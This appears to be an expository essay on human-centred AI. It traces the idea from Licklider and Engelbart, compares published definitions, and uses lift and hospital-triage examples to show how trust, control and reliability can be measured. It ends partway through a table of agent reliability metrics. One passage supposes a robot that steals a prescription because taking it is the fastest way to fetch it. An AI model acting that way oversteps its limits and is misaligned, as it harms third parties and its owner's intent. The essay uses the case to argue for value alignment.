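# Trust, control and reliability in human-centred AI: what they mean and how to put them into practice

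## What human-centred AI is and where it came from

Human-centred artificial intelligence (HCAI) is an approach to AI that starts from people's needs and values and aims to strengthen people rather than replace them. It is based mainly in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. Supporters expect systems built this way to be reliable, stay under human control and deserve their users' trust. Researchers still disagree about exactly what HCAI covers. The name came into wide use around 2018, but the central idea is much older.

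### Computers as an extension of the mind

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time preparing to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or showing an assistant how to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable before he could compare them in a few seconds.

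*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also handle the rare situations that no program had provided for. Licklider admitted that his evidence, a diary he kept of his own work, was thin, and the paper is better remembered for its proposal than for its data.

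Licklider also warned about systems whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. Their operators did whatever had proved too hard to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He conceded that the partnership between people and computers might not last, because he thought machines could eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. An Air Force study group's forecast left about 15 years for the partnership, and he allowed that the true figure might be 10 or 500. His case for keeping people in charge therefore rested mostly on performance, and it weakens as machines improve. Later advocates add grounds that do not depend on who performs better, such as human responsibility and dignity.

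In his October 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, looked for ways technology could directly help an individual understand complex situations. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), treats a person as one system with their physical tools, language, working methods and training. Engelbart imagined an electric typewriter with a pencil-like reader that would copy any passage the writer swept it across. This small convenience would change how people write. They could put down thoughts in any order, assemble each draft from pieces of the last, and so manage more complicated arguments than before. On this view, we should judge a tool by what a trained person achieves with it.

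Engelbart's report led Licklider, by then at the American defence research agency, to fund Engelbart's research centre, according to History of Information's *Douglas Engelbart Issues "Augmenting Human Intellect"*.

Both were thinking chiefly of professionals with hard problems, but the personal computer brought in everybody else. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, recall that the software makers of the 1980s began from the technology and neglected the needs of ordinary users. In response, HCI grew out of psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, founded a special interest group for HCI in 1982, which held its first conference in 1983. Its members practised user-centred design, also called human-centred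 design, which involves finding out what people need to do, trying early versions on them, and revising. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, places the turning point earlier, after the Second World War, when engineers began to adapt machines to their operators instead of making operators adapt through skill and training.

### The programmes of 2018 to 2020

Xu and colleagues believe that AI developers are now repeating the mistake of the 1980s, with worse consequences. They point to a public database of more than 1,000 AI accidents, including one in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and another in which a face-recognition error led to the arrest of an innocent person. The database shows that AI systems do harm, but not that neglect of users caused the harm or that HCI methods would have prevented it. Xu and colleagues are also HCI researchers calling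 on their own profession to act.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had made a similar appeal in a 2018 essay for the *New York Times*, which Google reposted as *How to make AI that's good for people*. Li set three goals for "human-centered AI": it should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, enhance people rather than replace them, and be guided at each step of its development by concern for its effects on people. Software might enhance a surgeon's work, for instance, by keeping track of mundane tasks and guarding against fatigue during an operation.

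These goals became the principles of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy announced in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). The institute opened on 18 March 2019 (some later histories give 2018) with 200 participating faculty from all seven Stanford schools, as Adams reported in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Xu (2019) set out a similar framework in *Toward human-centered AI*. Xu called for ethical design that avoids discrimination and does not replace people, technology that comes closer to human intelligence, and human-factors work to make AI explainable, comprehensible, useful and usable.

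Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a pioneer of HCI, agrees with Li and Xu that AI should strengthen people, but not that it should have more of the character of human intelligence. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, denies that computers are teammates or collaborators and wants designers to build powerful tools that people operate. Shneiderman (2022), in an overview also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, accepts imitating human behaviour as a scientific aim but thinks it misleads product designers.

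### Why AI is harder to design for than older software

Conventional software follows fixed rules, so the same input produces the same output, and a designer can, at least in principle, work through the cases in advance. Xu describes several ways AI differs, three of which matter most to designers.

An AI system's output is often probabilistic. A language model computes how likely each possible next word is and then usually draws one at random from the likelier candidates, so two identical requests may get different answers. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) notes that this makes it difficult to match what appears on the screen to what users expect. Many other AI systems are deterministic. An image classifier, for example, normally gives the same photograph the same label every time, but its designers still cannot list in advance which photographs it will mislabel.

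Behaviour also varies with context. A system that works well on data like its training data may work badly on other data, and the data it receives can drift from its training data after launch. Shneiderman gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to predict influenza outbreaks. It did well at first, but then search algorithms and users' habits changed in ways the programmers had not anticipated, the predictions went wrong, and Google withdrew the site.

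An AI system may also take the initiative by acting on cues in a person's behaviour or surroundings, whereas older programs wait for a command. The extreme case is the agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on other software or on the world. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a journey has approved the journey, but perhaps not each message, booking and payment along the way. A designer has to decide which of those steps should require the person's approval.

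Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, traced designers' difficulties to uncertainty about what an AI system can do and the complexity of its output. They also distinguished four levels of AI system, each with its own subset of these problems, so some systems are harder to design for than others. For example, a designer can draw a screen for each of a spam filter's two possible outputs, but not for every output of a system that writes prose. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) finds that both difficulties remain in generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, and that the complexity of output is more pronounced.

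This disrupts designers' usual process of exploring many sketches and narrowing them down to one. *GUIDE* (2026) deals with interfaces that an AI generates as it runs, so there is no final screen to choose. Designers of AI systems instead revise the model's written instructions and a set of test cases, and observe how the outputs change across the set. This makes measurement, which used to come near the end of a design project, part of the design work.

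The contrast between AI and older machinery is less clear-cut than a table suggests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not yet have some of the abilities they list for it, and that specialists dispute the line between "automation" and "autonomy". They use "automation" only for machines that perform well-defined tasks with predictable results, while Shneiderman applies it to AI as well. The wider usage is more convenient here, because people who hand work over to a machine need to know much the same things about either kind.

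### Shneiderman's scheme: reliable, safe and trustworthy

Shneiderman describes the aim of human-centred AI as building systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy, and assigns each quality to a different group of people.

Engineers are responsible for reliability. They keep audit trails, which are detailed logs of what the system did, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They run benchmark tests that the profession accepts, and they keep checking the data for errors and bias after launch, because the conditions of use will change. Managers are responsible for safety, and they build a culture in which staff report problems without waiting for an accident. Internal boards review failures and near misses, and the organisation publishes reports of its failures so that others can discuss them. Trustworthiness comes from outside the organisation. Government agencies regulate, independent bodies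 certify products, accounting firms audit the companies, and insurers compensate people for failures.

The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show why he wants more than good engineering. An automatic control system on the aircraft depended on a single sensor, which is a technical fault. Its designers also believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Benchmark tests of the software would not have exposed this second failing, which lay in how the company thought about its product.

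As a definition, however, the scheme is incomplete. It describes practices that should produce a reliable system, but a team could follow all of them and still produce an unreliable one. The team can use logs and tests to find out how a system performs, but somebody still has to decide what performance is good enough. Shneiderman relies on common sense here, remarking that users of mature technologies such as lifts and cameras know when these are trusted, reliable and safe. That is doubtful, because passengers cannot see a lift's brakes. They know that lifts seldom hurt anyone, and they know this because other people have inspected lifts for decades.

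Shneiderman's account of trust is also institutional. He takes his definition from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who describes trust as something that exists within a community whose members behave honestly and share norms. On this view, the way to raise trust is to have respected outsiders examine the work. Most experiments on trust in AI instead study the individual user, by having participants work with a system for a while and then answer questions about it. The two approaches measure different things, since users may distrust a certified system or trust an uncertified one. Shneiderman prefers the word "trustworthy" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it.

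Certification also suits machines that stay much the same after inspection, such as lifts, better than it suits some AI systems. If an AI system learns from use, or its maker replaces the underlying model, it may no longer be the system that the inspector examined.

### The basic terms in a lift

The lift is a useful example for defining terms because everyone knows what it is supposed to do. Xu lists it among the machines that are not AI, and Shneiderman uses it as a model of good design: a button lights to show that the system has registered the passenger's request, a display shows the car's progress, the doors open only at a floor, three redundant safety systems keep the car from falling, and firefighters have an override.

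Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, such as the machinery that replaced human lift operators. Human control is a person's ability to set what a system does, change it, stop it and undo its effects. Lift passengers have some control through the buttons, and a firefighter with the override has more. Human oversight means that a person watches a system and can step in. An attendant who follows a tower's lifts on a screen has oversight only if they can also halt them. Shneiderman's term "independent oversight" instead means that outside bodies review the makers and their products.

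Reliability is how dependably a system performs as required under stated conditions. It differs from how often the system is right on average. Suppose one lift fails at random on one trip in a hundred. Another fails whenever it is full, which happens on one trip in a hundred, and at no other time. Both succeed on 99% of trips, so only a statement of the conditions under which each fails shows the difference. In a small office the second might be the better choice, since the staff can learn to avoid the fault. In a hospital that has to move beds with several nurses around them, it would be useless.

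Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals, where the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system and the people who run it that would justify that trust. For a lift, these include sound brakes and an owner who pays for maintenance. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. A passenger who steps into a lift and lets the doors close is relying on it, whether or not they trust it.

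People confuse trust, reliance, control and reliability because they occur together in a good lift, but with a bad lift one can be present without another. A visitor to an office block sees a polished panel and a responsive button and steps in without a thought, trusting an unreliable lift that has stuck twice that week. A tenant on the eighteenth floor who uses a wheelchair has heard about both breakdowns and dreads the ride, but takes the lift every morning because the alternative is to stay at home. The tenant relies on the lift without trusting it. Another passenger has control of the lift, and can change floors or stop the car at will, but the motor still burns out between floors. A person can also trust a lift without relying on it, like a healthy clerk who has complete faith in it but climbs the stairs for exercise.

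### From words to measurements

To operationalise a concept is to turn it into something people can observe, measure or test. The owner of the office block might operationalise reliability as the share of trips, with no more than the permitted load, on which the lift reaches the chosen floor within two minutes. The claim "our lifts are reliable" can then be tested and found false. Any such measure leaves something out. This one counts a three-minute delay and three hours trapped in the lift as one failure each, so an owner who cares about the difference will need a second figure.

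To support a claim that the lift is reliable, controllable and trusted, the owner needs three separate measurements, because none can substitute for another. Records of the machine's performance are evidence of reliability. To measure control, the owner has to give passengers tasks, such as reopening the doors or calling for help from a stopped car, and record how many succeed and how long they take. Counting the buttons is not enough. Measuring trust requires evidence of both what passengers believe and what they do, since the two may differ. A questionnaire can measure belief. The share of people who ride is evidence of reliance only if they have an alternative, such as an open staircase. Even good figures for belief and reliance would show only whether passengers trust the lift. Whether they should trust it is a question of trustworthiness, which depends on the brakes, the maintenance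 and the inspector.

The same substitutions are tempting with AI. A company may cite its number of users as proof that people trust its product, though employers may have required many of them to use it. It may also cite a high test score as proof that people can depend on the system in their own work, or a stop button as proof that they can control it.

Each measurement also takes more work for AI than for a lift. An inspector can learn a good deal about how a lift will respond by pressing the button once, but a tester of a language model has to repeat the request, vary the wording and try other subjects to learn as much. Users who gain confidence in an AI system on one kind of task may trust it without good reason on another. A test of control has to cover the actions that an agent starts by itself, when the person in charge has asked for nothing and may not be watching.

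## Choosing a definition that a system could fail to meet

Anyone who calls an AI system human-centred has to decide what would count as failing to be so, just as someone testing whether a lift is reliable first has to decide what counts as a failed trip. The published definitions help less than one might expect, because they differ over which people matter and what a system must do for them, and some are so broad that it is hard to imagine a system that falls outside them.

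### Whom the main definitions centre

*Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023) collects the definitions that researchers use most. The most common is Shneiderman's, in which human-centred AI amplifies, augments and enhances human performance "in ways that make systems reliable, safe, and trustworthy". Such systems should also strengthen people's belief in their own abilities, encourage creativity, make clear who is responsible and help people take part in social life. The definition focuses mainly on the person who operates the system. The effect on performance is easy to test by comparing how well people do the work with and without the system. The rest is harder to test, because Shneiderman sets no level of reliability, safety or trustworthiness that a system has to reach.

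Xu's 2019 definition has the three components described earlier: ethical design, technology closer to human intelligence, and human-factors work. A later version by Xu and colleagues adds accountability to the ethics and shifts the technology component towards finding out what people need and testing prototypes with them. In the 2026 handbook chapter, Xu puts most weight on authority. An AI system may be a collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep the leading role and the final say. The strictest requirement in all these versions is that AI should not replace people, but it is difficult to apply because a program that sorts the post replaces a task even if the clerk keeps the job. To be testable, the requirement has to specify whether "replace" refers to a task, a decision or a job.

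*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) treats an AI system as part of a larger system that includes users, operators, clients and other people nearby. Riedl argues that a human-centred system must understand people and help them understand it. He illustrates the first requirement with a robot that a sick person sends to a pharmacy to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. The quickest method is to walk behind the counter, take the drug and leave. The robot would be following its instructions exactly, but it would be stealing, because its owner didn't think to tell it to pay. In earlier work on this scenario, Brent Harrison and Riedl trained software agents on written stories. People in stories usually pay for things, so the agents learned to prefer paying, although stealing was faster and cheaper.

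On the second capacity, Riedl points out that non-experts seldom want to know how a system works internally. They want a remedy, meaning a way to correct a failure or seek compensation for it, and for that they need to know roughly what went wrong. This suggests testing whether users can choose the right correction after reading the explanation. Asking them whether they feel they understand would be a poor substitute, because they could feel that they understand and still be mistaken about why the system acted. For example, Riedl describes a neural network that learns from the reasons people give for their own actions and then produces similar reasons for a machine's actions. These reasons increased non-experts' feelings of trust, rapport and comfort, but they are plausible justifications composed after the fact.

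The Stanford institute's definition is broader: AI should augment people's abilities, address society's needs and draw inspiration from human beings. By 2025 the institute was also stressing fair effects and widely shared benefits, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). A tool that doubled the output of a few well-paid specialists but left everyone else worse off might meet the first aim and fail the second. But there is no obvious way to measure "societal needs", and drawing inspiration from people is a way of doing research that may not benefit anyone.

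The widest definition comes from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. It gives human beings a moral status of primacy in civil, political, economic and social life, and expects AI to serve humanity and the common good by improving welfare and freedom. This covers people who never use the system and may not know it exists. A court can decide whether a system has violated a fundamental right, but it is much less clear who could decide whether a system has failed the common good. *Human centricity in AI governance* criticises policy documents more generally for using the idea mostly to refer to rights, which are necessary but not sufficient, and for using it so ambiguously that officials cannot tell how to put it into practice.

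| Definition | People at the centre | Main requirement | What a tester still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | Mainly the person operating the system | Better human performance from a reliable, safe and trustworthy system | How reliable is reliable enough |
| Xu | Users, and people whom the system might replace or treat unfairly | Ethical design, usable technology and final human authority | Whether "replace" refers to a task, a decision or a job |
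| Riedl | Users, operators, clients and people nearby | A system that understands people and that non-experts can understand | What a person should be able to do after an explanation |
| Stanford institute | Users and society | Stronger human abilities and attention to society's needs | Whose needs come first |
| EU expert group | Everyone | Human primacy, welfare and freedom | Who judges the common good |

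The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as human-centred. Suppose a bank buys software that lets a clerk decide twice as many loan applications a day without making more mistakes. The clerk's performance has improved, as Shneiderman wants. Riedl's definition also covers the applicants, so the software fails if they cannot find out why the bank turned them down. Under the EU group's definition, it could fail even with excellent explanations if the refusals fell unfairly on one part of the population. Shneiderman would probably object to such software too, since his definition also mentions trustworthiness and responsibility, but a salesman could quote only the part about performance.

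A definition can also cover the design process rather than the product. According to *Defining Human-centredness* (Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre, 2026), the international standard ISO 9241-210 describes human-centred design as an approach that aims to make systems usable and useful by focusing on their users. Designers must involve users throughout development and in the evaluation. A team can fail this requirement, and an auditor can check for this by asking for evidence that users took part, but meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee that the system will benefit its users.

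### How often researchers say what they mean

Many researchers who write about human-centred AI do not define it. In July 2022 Schmager and colleagues searched the academic database Scopus for papers with "human-centred AI" or a variant in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 215. They screened the abstracts and then the full texts to remove papers that dealt only with technical improvements or in which AI was incidental, which left 109. About two thirds of these did not define the term.

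The figure covers only papers that used the term prominently, so it is more informative than a count of passing mentions. But it comes from a single database, and from a few months before the release of ChatGPT brought many more people into the field. A missing definition matters when a paper concludes that a system is human-centred. It need not be a fault when, for example, a researcher who studies explanations defines and measures those carefully and uses "human-centred" only to indicate a general outlook.

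Mattsson and colleagues found an even larger gap in research on manufacturing. They searched for papers on Industry 4.0 and 5.0 (the digitalisation of factories, and a later European programme that gives more weight to workers' wellbeing) in which some form of the word "define" appeared within ten words of "human-centred". This search should favour papers that contain definitions, but 60 of the 72 they reviewed had none. The other 12 contained 14 definitions, five of them about AI. One describes human-centred production systems as supporting "humans, machines, and software to integrate virtual and physical worlds", which would cover nearly any computerised factory. Another lists nine principles for AI, one of which is just "Ethical". Mattsson and colleagues remark that few studies in the area prove that they are human-centred, which would be hard to do with definitions like these.

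Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped the field using peer-reviewed papers that explicitly mention human-centred AI, human-centred machine learning or a variant of either. They found some established clusters of research and two emerging areas, interaction with AI and ethical AI. They also report considerable ambiguity about what it means to frame, design and evaluate human-centred AI. For a buyer, the ambiguity about evaluation is the most serious. A team with a vague framing and an untidy design process can still produce a good system, but nobody can establish that it is good without an agreed way to evaluate it.

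Several reviewers have tried to improve on existing definitions by combining them. Schmager and colleagues saw two ideas in most of the definitions they reviewed: AI should augment people, and people should control AI. Their own 2023 definition, which joins the two, says that designers should use human-centred methods to understand purposes, values and desired properties, and should augment human abilities while maintaining human control. They should do so "by considering the necessity, context, and ethical and legal conditions" of the system, and should promote the wellbeing of individuals and society. "Considering" is a weak requirement, because a team could consider whether its system is necessary, conclude that it is not, build it anyway and arguably still comply. "Control" is also loose, because Schmager and colleagues use it for the governance and management of AI as well as for a person's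 ability to change or stop a system.

Their journal review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025), sorts the elements of the concept differently. Purposes now include augmentation, AI autonomy and automation. Values relate to ethics, safety and performance, while properties cover oversight, comprehension and integrity. The purposes have changed greatly since 2023, when the common ground was augmentation instead of replacement. A system that does a whole job by itself can now serve a recognised purpose of human-centred AI. Someone using Xu's definition and someone using this one could therefore disagree about whether the same driverless train can even be considered as human-centred AI.

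Separating values from properties does, however, show testers which terms still need defining before they can be checked. Oversight is a property, and an inspector can check for it by asking who watches the system and what they can do. An inspector cannot check for "ethics", which is a value, in the same way until somebody has said which conduct would be unethical.

Pyae (2025) drew 26 attributes of human-centredness from 81 definitions and asked 120 people to rate them. Trust averaged 5.72 out of 7 and control 5.38. Ratings for control also varied more, with a spread of 1.45 compared with 1.15 for trust. The averages differ by only about a third of a point, which is small compared with either spread, so it would be unwise to conclude that trust matters more than control.

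Even a large difference in ratings would leave both words undefined. One person who rates the importance of "control" as six may be thinking of an emergency stop, and another of the right to approve every action in advance. The average combines their answers as if they had rated the same thing. The wider spread for control might mean that people disagree about its importance or that they understand the word differently, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. A company that treats "trust" as a feature of the product rather than an attitude of the user may also try to increase it by persuasion, when nothing in the system's performance justifies it.

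### Objections to the concept and replies to them

Some critics think that better wording will not help. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Guest (2025) argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which a device appears to take over some mental work. This includes the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-uppers" who used to wake workers in the morning. A chatbot also depends on human thought, even though it seems to work alone. People wrote its training data and programmed it, and poorly paid workers whom its users never see help to refine its output. Since human thought is present in every case, the label "human-centred" does not distinguish any AI system from another.

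Defenders can reply that "human-centred" has two senses: a system may depend on people, or it may serve them. A garment factory, one of Guest's own examples, depends on its workers for everything but often treats them badly, so depending on people is not enough to make a system human-centred in the second sense. Guest's argument shows that all AI depends on people, but it doesn't settle whether some AI serves them better than the rest.

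Guest distinguishes three kinds of technology. Some enhances human thinking, which is beneficial, some replaces part of it without harm, and some displaces it, which deskills people and hides the labour of others. She demands that researchers in human-centred AI recognise displacement when it happens and act on it. A defender could use this distinction to define a human-centred system as one that enhances its users' abilities without displacing them.

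The test takes some judgement to apply. For a child who has not yet learned to add, Guest classes the calculator as displacement, because the child may never learn. For an adult who can already add, she calls it "likely enhancement" in one passage and neutral replacement in another. Since the classification depends on the user, it makes sense to name the users before judging the device. She is less flexible about recent AI, and classes large language models, image generators and chatbots all as harmful displacement, comparing them with essay writing, the work of artists and human companionship respectively. But a practised writer who uses a language model to look for mistakes in a finished draft seems closer to the adult with the calculator, so by Guest's own method that case deserves separate analysis.

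She also wants the field to reject the idea that benchmarks are meaningful. She mainly objects to inferring a human-like mind from a human-level score, and this is a strong objection because two very different processes can produce the same answers. But a hospital can count how many letters a program sorts correctly without making that inference, and it needs the count to find out whether the program works.

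Another objection is to the idea of the human used in the literature. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) identifies five characteristics of this idea in prominent texts: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Drawing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom human life is essentially political, it concludes that the texts leave out this side of life. The individualism matters in practice because a system may suit each of its users and still shift burdens from one group to another, which studies of one person at a screen would not detect.

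Defenders can answer only part of the objection by pointing to Stanford's reference to societal needs, the EU group's reference to the common good and Shneiderman's inclusion of outside regulators. The Stanford and EU definitions include society mainly as a beneficiary. They leave open how its members, who may want incompatible things, should help decide what counts as a benefit.

In *Problematizing "Empowerment" in HCAI*, Seberger, Choung and David (2023) examine how three visions of human-centred AI published between 2019 and 2022 use the word "empowerment". They argue that these visions assume AI will be everywhere, so users have already lost the choice of refusing it, and any power they then receive is granted from above, with conditions. Three texts are a small sample, and a study of rhetoric cannot show how much power the users of any actual system have. A company can best answer the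 criticism by stating who may decline to use its product, who may change it or switch it off, and what happens to them if they do. An employee who is free to ignore the software but loses a bonus each time has little power over it. If the company cannot answer these questions, the criticism applies to its product.

Other critics want a broader definition. *Rethinking Human-Centered AI* uses the work of the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to argue for a view of the human that includes vulnerability. Definitions built around performance and mastery do seem to suit a capable professional better than a frightened patient. "Humanity-centred" design extends the scope to whole populations and ecosystems over the long term. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, sympathises with its intentions but finds current accounts of it incoherent, which leaves designers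 unsure how to carry it out. Each group added to a definition also makes it harder to say what result would show that a system had failed that group.

### Writing down what would count as failure

People can judge a particular system without first settling these disputes. Those responsible for the system can choose a definition to judge it by, provided the definition is specific enough that the system could fail to meet it.

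They should begin by naming people. McGregor (2022), in *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*, notes that the "human" in human-centred AI sometimes means users and increasingly means humanity, which practitioners simplify to the "stakeholders" a system affects. His example is managing forest fires, where different groups want different things from one policy. Most of them could not write down their interests as a mathematical function, so McGregor proposes interactive displays that let people see what others want and negotiate the trade-offs. For a simpler project, a list may be enough, but it should have separate entries for the people who use the system and the people who live with its results. It should also mark those who cannot refuse the system and, to address Guest's point, those whose unseen work keeps it running.

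The definition should next state who benefits, what they gain, and compared with what. "Patients with urgent conditions see a specialist sooner than they do now" specifies all three, unlike "supports clinicians". People leave out the comparison most often, and without it they can credit a system with things that would have happened anyway.

For each aim, someone should write down before the trial what result would count as failure, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a disappointing figure is acceptable. They should also record who will check the result and what will follow from a failure, such as a redesign or withdrawal. To check that the threshold is not so low that any system would meet it, they can try the criteria on a system that everybody involved would reject. For example, a program might make 1,000 decisions and give an employee one hour to approve them all, or 3.6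 seconds each. If this passes as "human control", the criterion needs to be stricter.

### The referral letters

Suppose a hospital receives letters from family doctors who want a specialist to see their patients. A nurse reads each letter and marks it urgent or not urgent, and the urgent patients go to the front of the queue. The hospital is considering an AI system that would also read and mark the letters. To compare the two, the hospital asks a panel of specialists to decide which of 1,000 old letters were urgent. When each works alone, the nurse agrees with the panel on 800 letters and the AI agrees with the panel on 880. The hospital intends to keep the nurse involved but has not decided how.

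The nurse is the user, but the patients have the most to lose. They will probably never see the system and cannot opt out of it, and a definition centred only on the user would leave them out. Patients' interests can also conflict with one another, because each time the hospital wrongly marks a letter urgent, somebody else waits longer. The definition should take account of the family doctors too, who may have to change how they write their letters, and of the specialists, whose clinics will fill with the patients the system sends forward.

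The hospital hopes that patients with urgent conditions will see a specialist sooner than they do now. The number of correct marks is only indirect evidence of this. If the clinics have no free appointments, better marking will not shorten anyone's wait. The total also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the AI made. Its 120 errors might be mostly routine cases marked urgent, which is a nuisance, or mostly urgent cases marked routine, which could lead to deaths. The hospital therefore needs a separate limit on how many urgent letters the system marks as routine.

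A first draft of its criteria might look like this:

| Aim | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Benefit to patients | Urgent patients wait as long as before, or the nurse and the AI together miss more urgent letters than the nurse did alone |
| Better human performance | With the AI's help, the nurse marks 800 or fewer of the 1,000 letters correctly |
| Complementarity (the two do better together than either alone) | Together they mark 880 or fewer correctly |
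| Reliability | Accuracy falls below an agreed level on any kind of letter that the hospital regularly receives, such as scans of handwritten notes |
| Control | The nurse cannot change a mark before the hospital acts on it |
| Oversight | The nurse overlooks more than an agreed share of the wrong marks that testers have planted among the letters |
| Calibrated trust | The nurse is as confident in the AI on kinds of letter where it does badly as on those where it does well |
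| Appropriate reliance | The nurse accepts the AI's wrong marks about as often as its right ones |
| Keeping skills | After a year with the AI, the nurse working alone does clearly worse than before on a comparable set of letters |

The last row comes from Guest's worry about displacement, which a trial of a few weeks would be too short to detect. To answer Seberger and colleagues, the hospital should also record who agreed to these limits and who can suspend the system. If the nurse and the patients had no part in these decisions, the hospital should not describe the system as empowering them.

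Now suppose that in the trial the nurse and the AI together mark 850 letters correctly. The nurse used to manage 800, so the system meets Shneiderman's central requirement of better human performance. But Xu expects a well-designed combination to achieve what neither people nor AI can achieve alone. The system fails this test of complementarity, because the AI alone would have marked 30 more letters correctly.

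Which verdict matters depends on what the hospital claimed. It was right if it said that the AI would help the nurse, but wrong, at least with the present arrangement, if it kept the nurse because two readers would catch more mistakes than one. It may have another reason, such as that patients should be able to get an answer from a person who is responsible for the decision. If so, it should state that reason and test it. The arrangement would fail the test if a patient phoned to ask why the wait was so long and the nurse could neither explain the mark nor change it.

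## Specifying and measuring reliability

Under the hospital's draft criteria, its letter-reading system is unreliable if accuracy falls below an agreed level on any kind of letter the hospital regularly receives. This threshold is useful, but it doesn't cover what happens when the system reads the same letter twice or when a scanner fails halfway through a page. Engineers use a broader definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same wording in its framework for managing AI risk, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out.

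### Tasks, failures and conditions

Before testing a system against this definition, evaluators have to decide what the system must do, what counts as a failure, how long it must run without failing, and under which conditions.

An agent can finish a task without an error message and still get it wrong, so failure is harder to define than it looks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents simulated office work, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and graded each attempt by the state of the database afterwards. An attempt failed if the agent made a wrong change, missed a required one, or changed anything it should have left alone. Many failed attempts had ended normally after valid changes to the data, so a supervisor who counted only error messages would have missed them.

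The way a system reaches its result can matter too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy as failures even when the final answer is correct. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks the evidence for an answer and refers the case to a person. Counting referrals as successes makes sense for medical letters, but it needs a limit, because otherwise a useless system that referred every letter to the nurse would have no recorded failures.

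The time interval is awkward for software, which does not wear out as a lift's cable does. Pan and colleagues suggest that engineers count failures against use instead, measured in miles, hours of work or calls to other software. Their example is California, where companies testing self-driving cars report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. The records they use contain 479 of these events for four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, and dividing that count by the distance driven gives a rate. But a car can leave autonomous mode without crashing, so one that handed control back early as a precaution would look less reliable on this measure than one that carried on when it was unsafe to do so.

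The conditions include who uses the system, what they give it and what other software it depends on. Evidence collected under one set of conditions goes out of date when they change, so Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the surrounding workflow. The hospital might settle on the following:

| Part of the definition | The hospital's choice |
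|---|---|
| Perform as required | Mark each letter as the panel of specialists would |
| Without failure | Marking an urgent letter routine is a serious failure, and marking a routine letter urgent is a minor one. The system may pass up to 10% of letters to the nurse unmarked |
| For a given interval | Failures per 1,000 letters, with a new count after every change to the software |
| Under given conditions | Letters from local family doctors, typed or handwritten, including poor scans |

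In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the definition can be applied to AI agents yet. They argue that there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, no fixed mix of tasks to average over, and no stable operating conditions. They propose measuring several aspects of an agent's behaviour while the field works out the formal definitions. Their doubts apply mostly to general assistants, which people may ask to do almost anything. The hospital has an archive of real letters and knows what it wants done with them, so it can estimate a failure rate in the traditional way. It might therefore be possible to state a model's reliability precisely for one job, but not for its use as a general assistant.

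### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries with dangerous machinery judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. A robust system keeps working when conditions get worse, and a predictable one can identify when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, concerns how often the system breaks its rules and how much harm results. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

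| Dimension | Metric | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run into another |
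| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average spread in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when users phrase the instructions differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, within bands of confidence |
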